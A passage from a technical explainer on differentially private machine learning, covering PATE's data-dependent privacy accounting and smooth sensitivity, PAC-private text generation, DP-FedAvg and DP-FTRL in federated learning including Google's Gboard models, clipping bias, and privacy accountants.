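Here q is about 0.56, of which the runner-up alone contributes 0.375. If one teacher switched from the leader to the runner-up, the runner-up's chance of beating the leader would rise from 37.5% to 38.9%. That change is still small, but it matters when the student makes hundreds of queries.

### From q to a Rényi cost

The next step uses q to limit the Rényi divergence between the outputs on two adjacent datasets:

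D_λ ≤ 1/(λ − 1) · log[(1 − q) · A^(λ−1) + q · B^(λ−1)]

A limits how much more likely the expected winner can be on one dataset than on the other. B does the same, on average, for the other labels. Their formulas are

A = (1 − q) / (1 − (q · e^ρ₂)^((μ₂−1)/μ₂))

B = e^ρ₁ / q^(1/(μ₁−1))

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the worst-case costs of the same vote at two other orders, μ₁ and μ₂. The worst-case guarantee is still doing some work here. It ensures that an unlikely result on one dataset cannot become a common one when a single teacher changes its vote. If q is tiny for the real data, it must also be tiny for every adjacent dataset.

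The best choice of orders is μ₂ = σ√(log(1/q)), with μ₁ one higher. For the clear vote, μ₂ is about 106 and μ₁ about 107, so A is about 1.0001 and B about 1.14. At order 14, which Papernot and colleagues used for MNIST, the label's privacy loss is then about 0.0005. The worst-case loss at that order is 14/1,600, or 0.00875, 19 times as much.

The new bound does not apply to the close vote, because its proof requires q to be below about 0.24 in this case, and q is 0.56. The analysis therefore counts the full worst-case privacy loss of 0.00875 for that label. Even where the new bound applies, it can be higher than the worst-case bound if q is large. Both are valid upper limits on the same privacy loss, so the analysis uses the smaller one for each vote.

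With a unanimous vote of 250 to 0, the same formulas give a privacy loss of about 0.00003. Such votes were common on SVHN, where all five of the strong-agreement histograms that Wang and colleagues sampled were unanimous. This helps explain how the SVHN student could receive 3,098 labels within its privacy budget.

The MNIST votes were more mixed. The whole run had an average privacy loss of 1.18 at order 14, and the consensus tests account for about 0.2 of that if they are counted at their worst case. The remaining loss is about 0.0035 per label, or 40% of the worst case. Later exact calculations show that even this analysis overstates the loss.

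### How much the first version saved

The 2017 version of PATE already used a data-dependent analysis, with Laplace noise and an epsilon of 0.1 per vote. Papernot and colleagues first added up these epsilons with the advanced composition theorem, which gave totals of about 26 for 1,000 SVHN labels and 5.80 for 100 MNIST labels. The data-dependent analysis reduced these totals to 8.19 and 2.04.

Part of this reduction came from a better way of adding up the privacy loss from each vote, the moments accountant, which is closely related to Rényi accounting. Applying that accountant to the worst-case loss of each vote gives a total of about 21.9 for SVHN and 5.3 for MNIST, so most of the reduction came from the teachers' agreement.

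More agreement among the teachers could not have reduced the MNIST epsilon of 2.04 much further. The calculation used only orders up to 8, so converting to a delta of one in 100,000 added at least 1.44 to epsilon, which would have remained even if the votes had added nothing.

### An epsilon that reveals private information

The worst-case epsilon depends only on the noise, the number of questions and labels, and delta, so a developer can publish it freely. A data-dependent epsilon is calculated from the private votes, so publishing it can reveal private information. Suppose an attacker knows every record except one and has two candidates for the last. The attacker could train the teachers on each version of the data, calculate both epsilons, and see which matches the published figure.

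Papernot and colleagues recognised this problem in 2017 and wrote that the final epsilon "should not be revealed" as it stands. They proposed adding noise to the privacy cost before publishing it. In their experiments they skipped this step and reported the exact figures, although they estimated that the noise would have a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1.0 for SVHN.

Choosing the amount of noise is difficult because scaling it to the most that changing one teacher could alter the total privacy loss would add too much. Each teacher votes on every question, so changing one could affect the privacy loss of all 286 labels. At order 14, the worst-case total for those labels is about 2.5, and noise on that scale would obscure a true loss of 1.18.

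One teacher's actual effect is usually far smaller. In a clear vote, switching one teacher's vote barely changes q or the privacy loss. But a developer cannot scale the noise to the effect in the real dataset, because the amount of noise would then reveal something about the votes.

### Smooth sensitivity

The 2018 work solved this with smooth sensitivity, a method that Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007. It considers the real dataset and also datasets that differ from it by one, two or more changes:

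SS = max over d of e^(−βd) · LS_d

LS_d is the most that one further change could alter the privacy cost, starting from any dataset within d changes of the real one. The factor e^(−βd) gives less weight to more distant datasets, so the noise scale differs by a factor of at most e^β between adjacent datasets. For MNIST, β was 0.0329, so changing one record could alter the scale by at most about 3%.

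The expected smooth sensitivity for MNIST was 0.0618. Papernot and colleagues multiplied it by 6.23 to get Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. Publishing the noisy result releases more private information, which adds 0.52 to the Rényi cost. The published epsilon would be 2.52 plus the random noise. The 2.52 consists of 1.18 for the labels and tests, 0.52 for publishing the cost, and 0.82 for converting to an (epsilon, delta) guarantee.

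This sum divides log(1/δ) by 14, but the conversion theorem in the same paper divides by the order minus one, which would be 13. Using 13 would raise the epsilon slightly, to 2.07 before this step and 2.59 after it.

The appendix to the 2018 paper shows that the headline epsilons were calculated before this step. In the table below, the worst-case column applies the λ/σ² formula to the labels alone, without the consensus tests. The figures before and after adding noise are averages over the student's possible questions and test results, so some differ from the headline figures.

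| Dataset and rule | Worst case | Headline epsilon | Average before noise | Average after noise, with its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Confident-GNMax | 3.05 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.52 ± 0.385 |
| SVHN, Confident-GNMax | 12.3 | 4.96 | 4.96 | 5.45 ± 0.350 |
| Adult, Confident-GNMax | 4.2 | 1.90 | 1.68 | 2.09 ± 0.263 |
| Glyph, Confident-GNMax | 10.0 | 2.03 | 2.07 | 2.29 ± 0.152 |
| Glyph, Interactive-GNMax | not calculated | 0.837 | 0.837 | 1.00 ± 0.081 |

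The abstract's claim of "very strong privacy (ε < 1.0)" refers to the Glyph student, whose reported epsilon is 0.837. Including the privacy loss from publishing that number raises epsilon to about 1.00. The difference matters little in practice, but the developer could not safely have published the 0.837 figure.

Papernot and colleagues call the extra privacy loss modest and put it at less than 50% of the original estimate. The fixed part of epsilon rises by 10% to 26%. Adding one standard deviation of noise brings the MNIST increase to 45%, still under 50%, but adding two brings it to about 64%.

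The noise is as likely to lower the published figure as to raise it, so a reader who wants a safe upper limit has to add a margin, but the developer cannot publish the noise's standard deviation without further privacy analysis. For MNIST, 2.52 plus two standard deviations is 3.29, which is higher than the worst-case epsilon of 3.17. The developer would have done better to publish 3.17, which reveals nothing about the votes. On SVHN and Glyph, the data-dependent figure is still far below the worst case after adding two standard deviations.

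These results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned some settings with full access to the private data. To avoid this, they suggest choosing the order λ so that converting to delta uses about half the target epsilon, setting β to 0.4/λ, and using a noise multiplier between 2√((λ+1)/ε) and 4√((λ+1)/ε). For a target epsilon of 2 on MNIST, these rules of thumb give an order of about 12.5, a β of 0.032 and a multiplier between 5.2 and 10.4, all close to the tuned values.

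Chen and colleagues warn that a data-dependent PATE epsilon is not comparable with one from a data-independent method until the developer has done this extra analysis. Many comparisons between PATE and DP-SGD use the headline figures, which makes PATE look somewhat better than it should.

### Adding noise only when models disagree

GNMax adds the same amount of noise to every vote, and the privacy loss depends on how much the teachers agree. A newer approach fixes the privacy loss of each answer and varies the noise. In September 2026, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani) applied this approach to language models. It uses PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, which limits how much an attacker can learn about a secret drawn at random from a known set of possibilities.

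Their method builds on a classifier from Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*. The developer creates 128 overlapping subsets of the private records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains one model on each subset. The developer then secretly picks one subset at random. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the system takes these steps:

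1. All 128 models vote for a token.
2. The system measures how much the votes vary. It gives more weight to the subsets that an attacker would now consider most likely, given the earlier outputs.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the secretly chosen model's vote, in proportion to that variation, and releases the token with the highest result.
4. It updates the weights, as a well-informed attacker would.

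If all 128 models agree, the token reveals nothing about which subset is the real one, so the system adds no noise. PATE has to add noise even to a unanimous vote, because its guarantee also covers datasets on which a teacher would have voted differently.

The privacy budget limits mutual information, which measures how much, on average, the outputs reduce an attacker's uncertainty about the secret. Each token has a fixed budget b, and Zhu and colleagues proved that T answers use at most bT, even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. With b = 2^−32, a million answers use about 0.00023. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a record is in the secret subset can then guess correctly at most 51.08% of the time. The budget does not depend on the votes, so the developer can publish it without smooth sensitivity.

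At such a small budget, any disagreement among the models requires a lot of noise. If they split evenly between two tokens, the noise has a standard deviation of about 33,000, while the two possible votes are only 1.4 apart. If just one model out of 128 disagrees, the standard deviation is still nearly 5,800. The system therefore gives the agreed answer when the models are unanimous and otherwise picks almost at random from the tokens they voted for.

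This worked well in the experiments because the models usually made the same prediction. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani fine-tuned 128 versions of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. All 128 predicted the same next token 83.4% of the time. The private system predicted 42.4% of tokens correctly, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model fine-tuned without privacy. Running all 128 models took about five times as long as running one.

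Zhu and colleagues also trained a student that can answer unlimited questions, much as PATE does. They used 210,000 private labels for public ImageNet pictures. The student reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the membership bound was 50.49%.

### What the PAC guarantee leaves out

Zhu and colleagues compare their 51.08% limit with differential privacy at an epsilon of 0.04, since both allow an attacker who starts with even odds about the same success in membership inference. They acknowledge that the two definitions mean different things, and the differences are large.

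Differential privacy holds even if the attacker knows every record but one. The PAC guarantee assumes that the attacker knows all 128 possible subsets but has no outside information about which one is the secret subset. An attacker who knew whether a dozen or so records were in the secret subset could usually identify it without seeing any outputs, and would then know whether every other record was in it too.

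The guarantee also hides only whether a record was in the secret half of the data. It assumes the attacker already knows the full pool of records from which the developer drew the subsets, so it does not hide membership in that pool, which is the sensitive fact for an HIV clinic's patients.

Mutual information is also an average, so a small budget can still permit a rare but complete failure. Identifying the right subset out of 128 takes log 128, or about 4.85 units of information, so a budget of 0.00023 would allow a system to reveal the subset completely about once in 21,000 runs. The budget alone does not rule out such a failure, although the Gaussian noise used here would not produce one.

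Finally, limiting what an attacker can infer does not stop a model from repeating private text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani simulated perfect memorisation of a planted string by making the 64 models whose subsets contained the string vote for it. With enough noise, an attacker could not tell whether the secretly chosen subset contained the string. But the system still produced the string, about equally often whether or not that subset's model had memorised it.

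## How Gaussian noise is added to federated updates

Private federated learning adds Gaussian noise to the model's updates during training, so it works with any model that learns from gradients. Unlike PATE, it does not use votes, which makes it practical for text. It builds on federated averaging, a 2016 training method that had no formal privacy guarantee.

### A round of federated averaging

Suppose a company wants to improve the next-word suggestions on its phone keyboard. One round of training has four steps:

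1. The server picks some of the available phones and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model for several steps on its own user's text.
3. Each phone subtracts the model it received from the model it now has, and sends the difference to the server. This update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model.

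The company repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging, in which each phone trains for several steps before sending its update, gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy than sending a single gradient per round. The extra steps produce a larger update, which noise affects less, and the model needs fewer rounds.

Federated averaging also suits user-level privacy guarantees. Each user sends the server a single update per round, computed from everything they typed, so limiting the size of that update limits the user's total influence on the round.

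### Four changes that make it private

DP-FedAvg, the private version, changes how the server chooses users and how it combines their updates.

The server selects each user independently with probability q instead of selecting a fixed number of users. An attacker then cannot know whether a particular person took part in a round, which reduces the privacy loss from that round.

Each phone clips its update Δ to a maximum length S before sending it:

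clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖)

Clipping shrinks any update longer than S to length S without changing its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. Developers can instead clip each layer of a network separately, as long as the limits combine to a total of S.

Without clipping, adding noise would not guarantee privacy. If the server added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter, a user with very unusual text could still produce an update that moved one parameter by 1,000, and anyone who looked at the model would see the change. More noise would not help, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible user, and an even larger update would still stand out.

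The server also has to change how it averages. In an ordinary average, adding one user changes the denominator as well as the sum, and if very few users happen to be in the sample, one person can have a large effect. Let w_k be the weight of user k, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how much data the user has, and let W be the total weight of all users. DP-FedAvg can use a fixed denominator:

Σ w_k Δ_k / (qW)

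Here qW is the weight that the server expects to sample, and the sensitivity is S/(qW). The alternative is to divide by the sample's actual weight, but never by less than a set minimum:

Σ w_k Δ_k / max(qW_min, Σ w_k)

This version has a sensitivity of 2S/(qW_min), so it needs about twice as much noise. McMahan and colleagues found that the two versions trained equally well, and they used the fixed denominator in their main experiments.

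Finally, the server adds Gaussian noise to every parameter of the average. With the fixed denominator and noise multiplier z, the standard deviation is

σ = z · S / (qW)

If all users have equal weight, qW is just the expected number of users in a round.

### Why large populations get privacy cheaply

With a clip limit of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, each parameter gets noise with a standard deviation of 1 before the server divides by the number of users. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector then has a length of about √1,000,000, or 1,000.

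With 1,000 users in the round, dividing by 1,000 leaves a noise vector of length about 1. The average update cannot be longer than 1 either, and it reaches that length only if every user's update is at the clip limit and they all point in the same direction. With 10,000 users, the noise has a length of about 0.1. For n users and d parameters, the ratio of the noise to the largest possible average update is

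z√d / n

The clip limit S cancels out, because a higher limit raises the noise by the same factor.

The noise only has to hide one user's contribution, so its total amount does not depend on how many users take part. The useful signal grows with every user who joins. A company with millions of phones can therefore include more of them in each round until the noise is small relative to the signal. Doing so mainly requires more computation and network traffic.

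Ten hospitals cannot do this if the guarantee has to hide a whole hospital's dataset, because the noise vector in the example is then 100 times as long as the largest possible average. At the same noise multiplier, they could bring the ratio down to 0.1 only by training a model with a single parameter. Random sampling would not help much, since leaving out hospitals makes the average noisier. *Modular Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, takes Apple's research on private speech recognition as evidence that useful private models need more than 100,000 participants. This figure is only a rough guide, because the number needed depends on the size of the model and the noise multiplier.

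### The 2018 language model

McMahan and colleagues tested DP-FedAvg on public Reddit posts from 763,430 users, with 1,600 tokens from each. Their 1.35-million-parameter model predicted the next word. Without privacy, its first guess was right about 17.5% of the time after 4,120 rounds with 100 users each. They reported the same accuracy with privacy after 4,980 rounds with about 5,000 users each, at an epsilon of 4.6 and a delta of 10^−9. Training with privacy took roughly 60 times as much computation.

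The table shows the results after 5,000 rounds. The noise column applies the formula z√d/n, with a noise multiplier of 1.

| Users per round | Noise length relative to the clip limit | Epsilon with 763,430 users | Projected epsilon with 100 million users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without privacy | 0 | none | none | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 17.04% |
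| 1,250 | 0.93 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 16.33% |

Even noise nearly as long as the largest possible update reduced accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Noise from different rounds partly cancels out, while users' updates tend to push the model in similar directions. But with 100 users per round, the same noise multiplier made the noise about 12 times as long as the clip limit, which destroyed the model's accuracy.

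The private accuracies are estimates. To save computation, McMahan and colleagues trained with only 100 users per round but added the smaller amount of noise suited to 5,000, 1,667 or 1,250 users. The models they trained this way had no meaningful privacy guarantee. They checked the shortcut once, at the noise level for 1,250 users, and found that training with 100 users and with 1,250 gave almost identical accuracy. The epsilon of 1.2 is even further removed from the experiment. Nobody trained on 100 million users, so it was calculated by assuming that the population grows to that size and everything else stays the same.

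Noise could also have pushed the model towards very common words, because rare words get fewer real updates. McMahan and colleagues saw little sign of this until the noise was large enough to reduce overall accuracy. They took the model's 10,000-word vocabulary from a separate collection of text. Choosing it from the users' own posts would have required another private algorithm, because a rare word in the vocabulary can itself identify someone.

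### Why phones cannot be sampled at random

The epsilon of 4.6 assumes that every user has the same known chance of taking part in every round. A real phone takes part only when it is charging and on a suitable network, so the available group changes with the time of day. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that in a later Google project, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training for a Japanese keyboard model. Of these, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished. Phones were more likely to take part if they were available often or at times when few others were.

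By 2020, Google had used DP-FedAvg to train production keyboard models. It tested whether the models had memorised users' text, but without uniform sampling it could not give a strong formal privacy guarantee.

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) solved this with DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), an algorithm whose guarantee holds whatever order the users come in. To keep accuracy high without random sampling, it adds noise that is correlated from one round to the next.

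The current model depends on the sum of all updates so far. If the server adds independent noise in every round, the noise accumulates in this sum. After 1,023 rounds, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation about 32 (√1,023) times that of a single round.

DP-FTRL arranges the rounds in a binary tree instead. With eight rounds, the server keeps a noisy sum for each single round, for each pair (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), for each half (1–4 and 5–8), and for all eight. To get the total for the first seven rounds, it adds the noisy sums for 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the total contains three draws of noise instead of seven. After round 8, the server uses the noisy sum for 1–8, which replaces those three draws with one new draw.

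Each update now enters several sums, up to ten over 1,023 rounds, so each sum needs about √10, or 3.2, times as much noise to give the same guarantee to someone who takes part once. The final total combines ten of these sums, and its noise is 10 times that of a single independent round, compared with 32 times for independent noise. In the first few rounds, the tree gives noisier totals than independent noise does, since even the first total has 3.2 times as much noise.

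In their experiments, Kairouz and colleagues compared DP-FTRL with DP-SGD, which adds independent noise. When DP-SGD could not use random sampling, DP-FTRL was more accurate at every privacy level. When DP-SGD could sample perfectly, DP-FTRL was more accurate only at larger epsilons, unless it used more computation.

People who take part more than once complicate the calculation, because their updates enter more sums and can enter the same sum several times. The conference version of the paper did not account for this in trees that covered several passes over the data, so it understated the privacy loss. Kairouz and colleagues later published a correction, which, for long training runs, raised the epsilon at which DP-FTRL starts to outperform DP-SGD with sampling.

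### Google's keyboard

Google first used DP-FTRL in a released product in February 2022, for Spanish next-word prediction in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*). By 2023 it had trained and released more than twenty Gboard language models with DP-FTRL (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*). For two of them, US English and the Spanish of Spain, it also used secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Google then required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models.

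Each round used at least 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7. Xu and colleagues chose these numbers by scaling up small tests. They found that 500 phones with a multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. This is consistent with the formula z√d/n, since the ratio of the multiplier z to the number of phones n is almost the same in both cases. The larger group gives much stronger privacy.

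The privacy loss also depends on how often each phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. Google put a timer on each phone that made it wait between one and six days before taking part again. For the Spanish model, lengthening the wait from one day to six raised the minimum gap from 313 rounds to 526. With about 4.2 million phones and 6,500 per round, the gap could not have exceeded about 647 rounds. Portugal had only about 830,000 phones, so some took part up to eight times in 530 rounds, and its next-word model had the weakest guarantee of those Xu and colleagues list.

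The guarantee applies to a device, so it covers everything a person typed only if they use a single device.

In five European languages, the private models replaced older ones that predicted words by counting short word sequences, and people accepted suggestions 3% to 8% more often. In US English, where the earlier model was a neural network trained without privacy, acceptance fell by less than 0.4%. Training first on public web pages saved about 1,000 rounds of private training.

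In the newer version of Google's system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, phones no longer calculate updates. They encrypt their training data and upload it once. Google's servers then train the model inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor meant to keep even the operator from reading the data. The training program still clips each user's contribution and adds correlated noise.

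Because all the data is collected before training starts, the server can give every user an equal number of turns and space them as far apart as possible. In 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, the maximum number of times any phone took part fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between a phone's turns rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. The same privacy guarantee then needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54. Coverage also improved, and for the Japanese model, the new system used all 17.8 million uploads it collected in about six days.

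Google tested the English model on part of Gboard's user base, with 3.5 million devices in each group. By Google's measure, the model's privacy loss was a third of the current production model's, and people typed just as fast and corrected about as many words. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The largest model trained on the new system so far has 10 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot.

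Other organisations use federated learning. Daly and colleagues mention Apple's systems for Siri and its keyboard, a 2025 project on hospital records and a 2026 fraud-detection system for banks. They report no privacy guarantee for any of these systems, and federated learning does not provide one by itself.

### What clipping costs when users differ

Clipping shortens some updates more than others, so it can change the direction of the average. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three users and a single parameter x. The users' losses are ½(x − 4)², ½(2x − 1)² and ½(6x + 1)². At x = 0 the gradients are −4, −2 and 6, which sum to zero, so x = 0 minimizes their total loss.

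With a clip limit of 1, the gradients at 0 become −1, −1 and 1, which no longer cancel. Training therefore increases x until it reaches ½, where the clipped gradients are −1, 0 and 1. The third user's loss was the most sensitive to x, but clipping reduced that user's gradient from 6 to 1. Running more rounds or removing the noise would not fix this.

Clipping can also bring the result closer to the right answer. If each of these users trains to completion before sending an update, plain federated averaging settles at 13/9, the average of the three users' separate best values. With clipping, it settles at ⅔.

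Zhang and colleagues then measured the effect of clipping without noise on image models, setting the clip limit at half the average length of an update. On handwritten digits, AlexNet, an older network, lost 0.19 percentage points of accuracy when every client had a similar mix of digits, and 3.60 points when most of each client's images showed just two digits. ResNet-18, a newer design, lost 0.02 and 0.10 points in the same two settings. Its clients sent updates of similar length even when their data differed. If all the updates have the same length, clipping shrinks them equally and the average keeps its direction.

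ResNet-18 was more sensitive to noise than AlexNet. In a private version of the digits experiment with 1,920 clients, AlexNet lost 1.47 points to clipping and 0.16 to noise at an epsilon of 1.5. ResNet-18 lost nothing to clipping but 3.76 points to noise, even at a much looser epsilon of 5. ResNet-18 has 11.1 million parameters, compared with 3.3 million for AlexNet, so the same noise per parameter produces a longer noise vector.

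A higher clip limit reduces the bias but requires more noise. McMahan and colleagues got better results by lowering both the limit and the noise during training. Google tried an automatic method that privately estimates the typical length of an update and adjusts the limit to match. This saved some manual tuning, but a German model trained with it made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues found that a fixed limit worked at least as well, and used the automatic method mainly to choose that limit.

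Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* that earlier proofs that private federated learning works usually assumed either that gradients never exceed some maximum length or that clients' data differ only by a limited amount. Their method avoids both assumptions. Each client keeps an estimate of its usual update and sends the difference between its new update and that estimate, scaled to a length of at most 1, so that what the scaling removes in one round can still reach the server later.

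Two papers account for the bias explicitly. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) finds that clipping, noise and the choice of clients leave DP-FedAvg with an error that further training cannot remove. In *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026), the error bound has separate terms for clipping, which disappear when the clipping threshold is at least as large as the largest possible gradient norm.

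### How much accuracy is possible

A better algorithm could reduce the bias from clipping, but it could not make ten hospitals behave like ten thousand phones. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, prove a lower limit on the error of any algorithm that hides a client's whole dataset, even with a trusted server. Leaving out a constant, the limit is

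d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε²n²)

Here n is the number of clients, d is the number of parameters, and G measures how much the clients' gradients differ. The error is the squared length of the overall gradient at the finished model, which would be zero at a perfect solution. Squaring the noise ratio z√d/n also produces the factor d/n², so the earlier example reflects a real limit and not just a weakness of DP-FedAvg. Increasing the number of clients tenfold lowers the limit by a factor of 100.

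The number of records per client does not appear in the formula because the formula allows for the worst case, in which all of a hospital's records are identical and collecting more adds no information. Real hospitals should do better than this. If they treat similar patients, their gradients become more alike as their datasets grow, which makes G smaller.

Hospitals can also choose to protect individual patients instead of whole hospitals, and then the size of each dataset matters a great deal. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, published in May, study this case with every client adding its own noise. They measure privacy by a number μ. Telling whether one record was in the data is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, so a smaller μ means more privacy.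 Ignoring constants and logarithms, a client with n records is worth only

min(n, n²μ²/d)

records to the final model. The ordinary sampling error in a client's result falls in proportion to 1/n, while the squared error from its noise falls in proportion to 1/n². A client with more than about d/μ² records therefore loses little to privacy, and a much smaller client loses nearly everything.

Suppose the model has 100 parameters and μ is 0.5, which puts the threshold at 400 records. A hundred hospitals with 1,000 patients each have 100,000 records, and all of them count in full. Ten thousand phones with ten records each have the same total, but their records count as only about 2,500. Large populations lose their advantage here because each phone has to add its own noise to hide its records, instead of all the phones sharing one draw of noise.

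Small clients cause a second problem for federated averaging, even without privacy protections. A model fitted to a few records has a systematic error, or bias, and averaging many such models does not remove it. According to Auddy and colleagues, this bias becomes important once the number of clients is well above the square root of the total number of records, which is about 141 for 20,000 records. In simulations that split 20,000 records among more and more clients, federated averaging got worse much faster than the alternatives. One of these, FedNewton, adds a single correction step based on the curvature of the loss and tolerates many more clients.

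The theory assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, so it does not cover the clipping bias caused by differences between clients' data. Its bounds also apply only to models whose expected loss has a single lowest point, such as logistic regression. Neural networks do not meet this condition, but Auddy and colleagues adapted FedNewton for them by applying the correction only to the last layer.

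## How a budget is counted over many rounds

The Reddit model that McMahan and colleagues trained had a total epsilon of 4.6 after almost 5,000 rounds, an average of less than 0.001 per round. They calculated this total with a privacy accountant, a program that computes epsilon for a whole training run from the noise multiplier, the sampling rate (each user's chance of taking part in a round), the number of rounds and the chosen delta.

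Unlike PATE's data-dependent analysis, the accountant does not require the data or the trained model, so before training starts, a developer can calculate how much of the privacy budget a training plan would use. The clip limit does not affect the result, because the noise grows in proportion to the limit.

### Tracking the whole distribution of the loss

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more likely that output is with a person's data than without it. The noise is random, so the loss is random too. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) uses this to restate differential privacy. If L is the loss, the delta that goes with any epsilon is

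δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L))]

Only losses above epsilon count towards delta, and larger ones count more.

This explains why adding up epsilons overstates the privacy loss so much. In the earlier example of 100 Gaussian releases at a noise multiplier of 10, the loss from one release follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its epsilon of 0.57 lies nearly six standard deviations above the mean. Adding 100 of these gives 57, as if a loss that extreme occurred in every release. The losses partly cancel out, and their total has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so even a total of 5 is very unlikely.

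Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant in 2016 to take advantage of this. For each round it calculates log E[e^(λL)] for a range of values of λ. These numbers, called log moments, simply add up over the rounds. For a total of M(λ), the accountant reports the smallest value of

ε = (M(λ) + log(1/δ)) / λ

This is Rényi accounting in a different notation, since each log moment is λ times the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1.

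Newer accountants compute the distribution of the privacy loss itself on a fine grid of values. To add another round, they combine two distributions using a fast Fourier transform, which speeds up the calculation. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, consider these accountants accurate enough to treat as exact, apart from rounding errors.

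Gaussian differential privacy instead summarises the privacy loss with a number, μ. Auddy and colleagues used μ because it is exact for Gaussian noise. A Gaussian release with noise multiplier z has μ = 1/z, and the square of the total μ is the sum of the squares for each release. The 100 releases above therefore have a total μ of 1. At a fixed total μ, four times as many rounds require twice as much noise in each round. In simulations by Auddy and colleagues, adding rounds first reduced the error and then increased it.

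With random sampling, the usual formula for μ is only an approximation for long runs, and it can make training look more private than it is. Gomez and colleagues avoid this by running a numerical accountant and then finding the smallest μ that does not understate the privacy loss it computes.

### Why sampling saves so much

Random sampling leaves an attacker unsure who took part in a round, and a short formula gives the saving. Suppose a round would have an epsilon of ε if everyone took part. Including each user independently with probability q reduces this to

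log(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

and multiplies delta by q. An epsilon of 1 falls to about 0.0017 when q is 0.001. This is amplification by sampling.

McMahan and colleagues used the moments accountant to show how the saving in privacy budget depends on the training plan. They set delta to the number of users raised to the power −1.1, which is about 2.5 × 10^−7 for a million users.

| Total users | Users per round | Noise multiplier | Epsilon after 1 round | After 10,000 rounds | After 1 million rounds |
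|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 8.49 | 187 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With a million users and 1,000 per round, each user takes part in about ten of the 10,000 rounds, and epsilon is 1.39. If everyone took part in every round at the same noise multiplier, the Rényi formula would give an epsilon of about 5,550.

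Using 10,000 users per round instead of 1,000 makes the noise in the average update ten times smaller, but it raises epsilon from 1.39 to 8.49. After a million rounds, the increase is from 8.13 to 187. A larger population avoids this trade-off. Going from 100 users out of 100,000 to 1,000 out of a million also makes the noise ten times smaller, but epsilon barely changes because the sampling rate stays the same.

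Because of the accounting method, the table's epsilon is 1.17 after the first round and rises by only 0.22 over the next 9,999. With 1,000 users per round, log(1/δ) is about 15.2 and the best λ for a single round is 13, so the conversion to epsilon alone adds 1.17. An exact calculation for one round gives an epsilon of about 0.03. Adding even that smaller figure 10,000 times would give more than 300, with a total delta of 0.0025.

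### What Gboard's rho means

Google describes its keyboard models with a different number, ρ (rho), from zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if its Rényi cost is at most ρλ at every order λ above 1. A Gaussian release with noise multiplier z has ρ = 1/(2z²), and the ρ values of successive releases add up. Choosing the best order in the Rényi conversion gives

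ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ))

McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, reported a ρ of 0.81 for Google's first DP-FTRL model, which predicted words in Spanish and was trained for 2,000 rounds over six days. At a delta of 10^−10, this ρ converts to an epsilon of about 9.4. Xu and colleagues reported ρ values between 0.2 and 2 for later models, or epsilons of about 4.5 to 15.6 at the same delta.

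Tighter conversions give a somewhat smaller epsilon. The table compares the formula with Google's published figures for four next-word models, all at a delta of 10^−10.

| Model | ρ | Epsilon from the formula | Google's epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English, with secure aggregation | 0.25 | 5.0 | 4.49 |
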